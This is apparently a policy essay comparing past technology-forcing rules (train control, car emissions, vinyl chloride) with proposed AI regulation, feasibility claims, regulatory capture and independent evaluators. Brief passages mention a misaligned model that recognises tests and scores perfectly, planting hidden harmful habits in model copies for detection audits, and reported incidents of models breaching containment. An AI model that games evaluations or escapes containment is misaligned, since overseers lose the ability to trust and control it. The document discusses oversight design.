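In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress ordered railways to install positive train control on their main passenger lines and on lines carrying the most dangerous chemicals by the end of 2015. The system tracks trains and automatically brakes any that are about to pass a stop signal, go too fast, enter a work zone or cross a wrongly set switch. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, already used something similar in the north-east, but no system could yet work across nearly 58,000 miles of track and about 40 railways.

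Radio spectrum was one cause of delay, because trains, trackside equipment and control centres have to exchange data by radio and Congress had not reserved any frequencies for them. The large freight railways bought licences together, while commuter railways had to negotiate for their own in crowded cities. In 2013 the communications regulator also halted work on thousands of antenna poles because the railways had not completed the required reviews of historic and tribal sites. Agreeing on a faster review procedure took about a year.

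The systems also had to be interoperable. American trains often run on other companies' tracks, so one railway's locomotive has to be able to process another's signals. The railways had to agree on common message formats and test their equipment together, and one that fell behind could delay neighbouring railways. Amtrak's existing system used different technology from the freight railways' choice.

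Only a few suppliers made the equipment and software that the railways all needed at once, and they still had to design some of it. GAO warned in 2010 and again in 2013 about the risk of delay.

By autumn 2015, most railways were far from finished. Several said they would stop carrying passengers and certain chemicals on the affected lines rather than break the law. Congress then extended the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had installed their equipment, acquired spectrum and trained their staff. The railways finished in December 2020.

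People died during the delay in accidents that the system could have prevented. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight. But the railway regulator had estimated that the mandate would cost about twenty times what its safety benefits were worth, so the mandate was questionable even if the railways had met the deadline.

### Why some rules worked better than others

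| | Car emissions | Vinyl chloride | Lead smelters | Train control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile | Parts per million in air | Micrograms per cubic metre | A certified system on every required line |
| Technical path | Catalysts already in test cars | Known controls, still improving | Partly unproven technology | Working parts, but no shared system |
| Regulated firms | A few large carmakers | 21 companies making PVC | Many small, poor firms | About 40 railways that had to cooperate |
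| Penalty | Up to $10,000 a car, too severe to use on everyone | Ordinary workplace fines | Lenient enforcement | Fines, or halting trains |
| Safety valve | One-year suspension | Respirators | Respirators | None until 2015 |
| Result | Five or more years late | Early | Limit not met by 1994 | Five years late |

All four rules had a measurable target, so that can't explain why their results differed. A measurable target is better seen as a precondition, since a company can't aim for a limit it can't measure. The technical path seems to matter most. The vinyl chloride industry already had several working methods, and each company could use them without waiting for anyone else. The lead industry was short of both money and proven technology, and the railways depended on each other and on the same suppliers. Four cases can't prove which condition is decisive, but they can help identify which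 AI rules are likely to have trouble.

### Would AI rules meet these conditions?

Some AI requirements would extend techniques that already work. Developers can better protect a model's parameters from theft by restricting which employees and machines have access to them, and can improve the detection of watermarks in long texts. A rule that a model must resist every attempt to get around its safeguards is more like the lead rule, because it depends on an invention that nobody can schedule. That invention might come sooner, since AI research moves much faster than smelting. But people keep finding new ways around AI safeguards, a problem factory ventilation doesn't have, so a safeguard that meets the target this year may fail next year.

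Rules on the most capable models have the advantage of covering only about a dozen companies. Each can strengthen its own safeguards, as each PVC maker could improve its own plant. Rules on marking AI-generated content are more like those on train control. They cover thousands of app developers, and readers can check a text from an unknown source only if detectors work across companies.

Rules that rely on outside auditors can also fail if no one is willing to do the auditing. In 1988 OSHA allowed American factories to use metal presses that start automatically when a sensor shows the worker is clear, if an independent body certified them. Similar presses had already raised productivity in Europe. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that six years later almost no American factory had adopted them, because potential certifiers feared expensive lawsuits and saw little profit in the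 work. A law requiring an independent audit of every powerful AI model could fail in the same way unless it settles who is liable when an auditor misses something.

A penalty works only if companies believe the government will use it. The D.C. Circuit thought the EPA would never shut down the car industry, on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The railways' threat to halt their trains helped persuade Congress to move the deadline. AI regulators may be in a stronger position, because customers can usually keep using the old model if a regulator blocks a new one, so the public loses an improvement rather than a service. The threat to block a model becomes less credible if officials believe a foreign rival will release a similar one within months.

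A safety valve should help companies that have tried and failed without rewarding those that have waited. The 1970 Clean Air Act required good faith, and the 2015 extension for railways required installed equipment. The European Union's late postponement of its high-risk AI rules applied to every provider, regardless of how much it had prepared. The court's point about Ford and General Motors also applies to AI, because strong safeguards can make a model slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests. A company that adopts them early therefore loses customers if the government relaxes the rule at the last moment. A regulator could reduce this problem by deciding on extensions a year ahead and requiring interim measures from companies that receive them.

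### Measurable safeguards and proven alignment

Suppose a law allows a model to help with no more than one in 1,000 requests to make a dangerous pathogen, as measured on a secret set of test questions. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and the model never helps, they can be 95% confident that it meets the target on questions of that kind. A developer whose model fails 40 times in 1,000 can change the model and test it again to see whether the rate has fallen, much as Goodrich could track the fall in its exposure levels.

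The law could set similar targets for how quickly a developer can shut down its own service or how many attempted thefts its security team detects in an exercise.

Calling a model aligned is a claim about what it would do in any situation, including ones in which it could cause harm without anyone noticing. Testers can't try all those situations, and a badly aligned model that recognised the test could still get a perfect score. If a law required developers to prove alignment, a company couldn't tell whether it was 10% or 90% of the way there.

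Legislators could set a narrower target instead. An outside team could secretly train harmful habits into copies of a model, and the developer would have to find at least nine out of ten of these habits. This would give engineers a score to improve, but meeting the target would not show that they could find a harmful habit that arose on its own during training.

Rules can also encourage better measurement. In 1984, OSHA set its limit for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, at 1 ppm because it could not rely on measurements below that level. Some experts wanted a limit of 0.1 ppm. Concern about the gas prompted manufacturers to develop better instruments, which largely removed the obstacle soon afterwards. Alignment researchers have a harder problem, because the chemists knew what they were trying to detect. Still, a law could require developers to give outside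 researchers access to their models and to help pay for new tests, even before a reliable test exists.

### Should an unsafe product wait?

One answer is that a hazardous product should stay off the market until someone can make it safe. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, however long that takes. After two crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX until Boeing had fixed it, which took 20 months. On this view, a developer who says that a safety requirement is infeasible has given a reason to withhold the model rather than weaken the requirement. The argument is strongest for a model that could help cause mass deaths, especially if the developer plans to let people download it.

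Opponents reply that delay also does harm, since people go without the product's benefits. Delay can even make the original problem worse. The D.C. Circuit worried that if 1975 cars were expensive and unpleasant to drive, people would keep their older, dirtier ones and total pollution might rise. AI users could similarly stay with older models that have weaker safeguards.

Opponents also argue that developers would move abroad. Whether this would help them depends on what the law covers. The emission limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, including those of foreign manufacturers such as Volvo, the first company to request a suspension, so moving a factory would not have helped anyone avoid them. A country can likewise restrict which models companies offer to its residents, wherever the models were trained. But cars pollute where people drive them, whereas someone can use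 a foreign model to attack a country that has banned it. One country's restriction protects less against such risks unless other countries adopt it too, although it may still slow development if most of the leading companies are based there.

The court's method of comparing the harm from each possible mistake is useful for AI, even though it favoured a suspension in 1973. A wrongly granted suspension would have meant one more year of somewhat dirtier cars. A wrongly released AI model could do far more damage, or almost none, depending on what it can do. If tests have shown that a model can carry out serious attacks and its safeguards fail a measurable target, withholding it is reasonable even if the developer can't say when it will be able to comply. But there is no accepted test for alignment, so a requirement to prove it before release would amount to an indefinite ban on every model covered.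 Some people think such a ban is justified, and legislators who agree should defend it openly as a ban and say what evidence would end it.

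## Who should judge whether a requirement is feasible?

A regulator with its own engineers is probably the best judge of whether an AI requirement is feasible, as long as companies have to open their records to it and prove any claim that they can't comply. No AI regulator fully meets these conditions yet. Most of the engineers who understand frontier models work for the companies that would pay to meet the requirement, and outsiders usually see only what those companies choose to show them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a dilemma in which policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer.

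### True, mistaken and strategic claims

A company that calls a requirement infeasible may be right, as developers were when they told California's legislature that they couldn't shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. The PVC manufacturers who said they could never meet the vinyl chloride limit were wrong, but they may have believed it, since a government consultant with no factory to protect was almost as pessimistic. A claim is strategic if the company makes it to escape the requirement, whether or not its engineers believe it.

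OpenAI reportedly feared losing users if it watermarked ChatGPT's text, yet its technical objections to watermarking were sound. A regulator therefore can't dismiss a company's claim about feasibility just because the company would benefit from being believed, and needs other evidence to judge it.

| Evidence | The claim is true | The company is mistaken | The company is bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
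| Records of its own attempts | Serious attempts failed for a known reason | It tried few methods, or only familiar ones | It stopped early, or left out successful tests |
| Attempts by outside engineers | They fail too | They succeed or make quick progress | They succeed once they have access |
| Statements to customers and investors | Consistent | Consistent | More optimistic |
| Reaction to a method that works | No such method exists yet | It adopts the method | It finds a new objection |

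None of these signs is conclusive, since an honest company may raise a new objection because it has found a new problem. The records are probably the most useful. When General Motors asked for more time to meet the 1975 emission limits, it had hardly tested the best type of catalyst, so its poor results were weak evidence of what was possible.

It also helps if the claim is precise enough for an outside engineer to test, such as "no existing watermark survives paraphrasing by another model" rather than "the rule is unworkable".

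Regulators should be just as careful with claims that something is feasible. A company that sells content detectors benefits if the law requires them, and one that has already built an expensive safeguard may want the law to make its competitors build it too.

### Industry influence on the advice

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying that improves a rule therefore isn't capture, nor is a bad rule that industry didn't influence.

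The experts raised agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about a model, in nine. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One example of weakening a rule was an attempt to raise the EU AI Act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

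A former congressional staffer told researchers that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. This is a particular danger in disputes about feasibility, because the company has the data and can produce more, while groups that would be affected by the technology but employ no engineers drop out of the discussion. Academics can't always make up for this, because many depend on companies for funding or computing power.

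The study is better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed. The interviewees were not a random sample, the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage of large AI events instead of interviews. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports have a similar limitation, since they usually show a company's aims more clearly than its effect on policy.

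Excluding AI companies would still leave other interested groups in the debate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, lawyers, healthcare providers and other groups whose income AI threatens could also sway a central regulator. Accusations of capture need evidence too, because industry interests can make them to block regulation, as *Reverse regulatory capture* describes.

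### The European Union's panel of 60 experts

The EU AI Act's scientific panel is an attempt to get expert advice from people who don't work for AI companies. The Commission advertised for 60 members in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed them a year later (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By then, the rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months.

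The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. During that time they can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of an EU country or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

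An earlier draft would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final test makes it easier to recruit people who know the industry, but relies more on experts' declarations. The regulation sets no waiting period between a job at an AI company and a seat on the panel. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a period for auditors, whether they are joining from an AI company or leaving for one.

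The panel can request information from a company and can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk. When all 60 seats are filled, a request needs the support of 20 members and an alert needs 31. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether a request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. The company's documents go only to the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two, so the other members may have to vote on an alert without seeing all the evidence.

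The AI Office also has two weeks to act on an alert or close it, and the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed one. Panel members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. So the panel is more independent of AI companies than of the Commission, which selects its members and assigns their tasks.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it had already contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case of a model breaching containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. This use of the panel is promising because its experts know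 what to ask and the Commission can legally demand answers. But the panel is still working out its first projects, so it has no record yet of judging whether a requirement is feasible.

Companies can contribute through a separate body, the Advisory Forum. The Commission also appointed its 174 members, who come from industry, universities and civil society, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). Keeping the two bodies apart makes it easier to tell whose advice comes with a commercial interest.

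### Government institutes and standards committees

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has a large technical staff who test models themselves, so it can check some feasibility claims directly. If a company says that no safeguard can resist a determined attacker for more than an hour, the institute can attack several companies' safeguards and time how long each one lasts. But the institute is part of a government department and isn't a regulator. It also depends on voluntary agreements for early access to models, so embarrassing a company may make the next agreement harder to negotiate.

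The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose long experience in measurement is useful because many disputes about feasibility are about whether anyone can measure compliance. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. The new role may improve the center's access to companies, but the change also shows how quickly a new administration can alter the priorities of a body without a firm basis in law.

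Standards committees have more practical influence than either institute, because their standards carry legal weight in Europe. Committee members know how engineers build products, but they usually need an employer that will pay for their time. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies have more resources for this work and that their over-representation could lead to capture. One suspected that some companies might be deliberately delaying the committees, but the delays to the European AI standards have simpler explanations.

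### Two older models

The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get technical advice that didn't come from the president's agencies or from lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. For each study, its staff consulted an advisory panel that often included people from industry, but the staff wrote the report. The reports usually set out options instead of recommending one.

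This arrangement let the office disagree with the government, as it did over Soviet compliance with the limit on nuclear tests. It could also check old forecasts, which few agencies do with their own. But it had no power over decisions, and its studies often took more than a year. A new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending closed it in 1995. Its last annual budget was about $22 million, or a little under $50 million in today's money. That is about half of Clark's estimate of the cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations.

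Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees advise on which alternatives to the controlled chemicals are feasible, and member governments make the decisions. The panel and committees include many experts who work for companies that make or use those chemicals, and these experts disclose their interests.

The panel's role in exemptions is especially relevant to AI. Rich countries had to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food, by 2005. A government could request an exemption for a particular use if losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market and no technically and economically feasible alternative was available. It also had to show that growers or researchers were making an appropriate effort to find one. A technical committee reviewed each request, and the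 member governments then approved a quantity for a particular year.

Governments couldn't agree on the first exemptions in 2003 and had to hold an extra meeting the following spring. The United States still received an exemption for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Growers got the time they needed but had to keep justifying it, and by 2016 the exempted amount had fallen below 1% of the 1991 level. The United States then stopped requesting exemptions for farming.

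Industry experts were useful to the ozone panel partly because their interests conflicted. A company that sold a substitute wanted to show that it worked, while a company that depended on the old chemical wanted to show that the substitute didn't. A panel of the leading AI developers would have less of this conflict, because most safeguards burden them all in similar ways. It would work better if it also included security firms, insurers, makers of competing safeguards and organisations that use AI models.

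### Burden of proof, waivers and pilots

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test puts it on the employer, whereas OSHA had to defend the feasibility of its limits in court. It makes sense to put the burden on a large AI developer, since it holds the test results, cost figures and engineering records. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model may have none of these, so the regulator should ask it for less evidence or get the evidence from the model's developer.

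The developer must also be able to meet the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a safeguard will never exist. A regulator can instead ask a developer to show that it tried the leading methods, explain why they failed and propose the best protection it can offer in the meantime.

A time-limited waiver is useful if the developer meets that burden. It should cover a particular duty and product, and end on a set date unless the company applies again with new evidence. Like the methyl bromide exemptions, it should require the company to keep looking for a solution. The regulator could publish its reasons without the trade secrets, so that another company or a university could say if it had already solved the problem. The main disadvantage is the work of reviewing applications. A regulator could manage this for a dozen frontier developers but not for thousands of app makers, so a shared rule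 for small companies would be more practical.

A pilot test can settle some questions before a duty applies to everyone. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the act. Regulators could use similar trials to test requirements. Before requiring watermarks in text, for example, a regulator could have 20 companies of different sizes mark their output for three months and ask outsiders to try to detect and remove the marks. The trial would have to include some reluctant companies, because volunteers tend to expect to succeed.

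### Message scanning and certified technology

Under section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom or a body it appoints can accredit only technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy, which a government minister approves and publishes after advice from Ofcom. Before giving an order, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person and consider whether the order is necessary and proportionate, taking into account its effects on privacy and free expression.

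The dispute was about end-to-end encryption, which ensures that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. A service that uses it can't scan messages on its servers, so it would have to weaken the encryption or scan each message on the user's phone before encrypting it. Security researchers warned that such a scanner could be misused or attacked, and Signal said it would leave Britain rather than undermine its encryption. The power to order scanning stayed in the bill, but in September 2023, shortly before the bill became law, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use that power only where scanning was technically feasible and the technology had met the accuracy standards.

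Accuracy is hard to achieve at this scale. Suppose people send a billion images a day through a service, 10,000 of them illegal, and a scanner finds 90% of the illegal ones but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,000 images and wrongly flag about 100,000, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Software that matches known images can do much better, but it can't recognise new ones.

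Certification protects companies from having to use a technology before someone has tested it. It also let Parliament pass the law without first settling the engineering dispute, but this meant politicians could claim to have acted while leaving the hardest decision to others. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards only in December 2024, more than a year after the act passed.

An accuracy standard also can't settle the dispute about encryption, because a scanner can be very accurate and still create a new way to spy on people. Ofcom has to weigh that risk separately when it considers an order. The act lets Ofcom order a service to make its best efforts to develop or find suitable technology, so a lack of accredited products doesn't completely protect a company. An AI law that relied on accreditation would need to specify which properties the certifier must test, such as accuracy,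 security and cost, and what happens if nothing passes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops, permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, and freedom to publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

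Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

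Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A public authority sends the bank examiners and the bank can't refuse them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

METR is financially more independent than most auditors. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies provide access and free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic, concluding that the part of a risk report on the dangers of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticise a company.

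Other evaluators have terms that give them less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

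OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues convincingly that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

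Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the uncertainty alone could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

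These agreements are about assessing risk, so they don't yet help a regulator decide whether a legal requirement is feasible. But an embedded evaluator could see whether a company had seriously tried to build a safeguard, what it cost and why it failed. A law could let the regulator ask the evaluator these questions in confidence.

Companies could also lose the power to choose their evaluators. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, itself a developer, has proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the developer and that a rating and assignment system stop companies from picking the most lenient one. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from a provider's management, finances and operations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop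 on the proposal with experts from 19 organisations.

| Institution | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | 60 outside specialists | No jobs or compromising contracts with AI providers | Through the AI Office | Can issue alerts, which the AI Office can close |
| UK AI Security Institute | Large technical staff | Part of a government department | Voluntary agreements | Advice and publication |
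| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Measurement and model testing | Part of the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | Advice and publication |
| Standards committees | Working engineers | Employers often pay for members' time | What members choose to share | Standards that carry legal weight |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Permanent staff and outside panels | Oversight shared equally by two parties | Mostly voluntary | Advice to Congress |
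| Montreal Protocol panel | Many industry specialists | Disclosed interests, often opposed to each other | Exemption requests and members' own knowledge | Recommendations; governments decide |
| Embedded evaluators | Specialists in testing models | Companies choose them | The deepest, with exclusions | Publication, sometimes only with approval |

### Practitioners, public engineers or politicians?

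Some people would leave the judgement largely to practitioners. Engineers who run large training jobs know about problems that outsiders may not think of, and a rule that ignores those problems can waste years of work. The European and Chinese drafts that demanded faultless training data would probably have been different if their writers had built a large dataset themselves. But practitioners tend to judge a requirement by the methods they already use, and can underestimate what they could achieve, as the PVC manufacturers did.

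Others would build up expertise in government. Public engineers can test a company's claim, compare it with what competitors have achieved and recall similar claims the industry has made before. They would cost far less than the models they examined. Keeping them is harder, because AI companies pay much more and hire people who know how regulators think. Public engineers can also be wrong, as the EPA was when it predicted that cars would get cleaner with age, so companies and others should be able to challenge their forecasts.

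There is also a democratic argument that elected bodies should set the goal and engineers should advise only on the means. An engineer can estimate how many innocent images a scanner will flag, but has no special authority to decide how many are acceptable for each abuser caught. If experts present that decision as a judgment about feasibility, voters can't see that it is a political choice. Wei and colleagues' finding about technical details supports this argument, because a company that can't win support for weaker protection may have more success arguing about methods.

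Legislators can't set a sensible goal without knowing roughly what is achievable. They could ask for a range of options, like those the Office of Technology Assessment provided, and choose how much risk and cost to accept. The regulator would then decide whether a company can comply by the deadline, using the company's evidence and the regulator's own tests. If it finds that no company can, it should tell the legislature openly, because the choice between waiting, accepting a weaker safeguard and keeping the product off the market is a political one.
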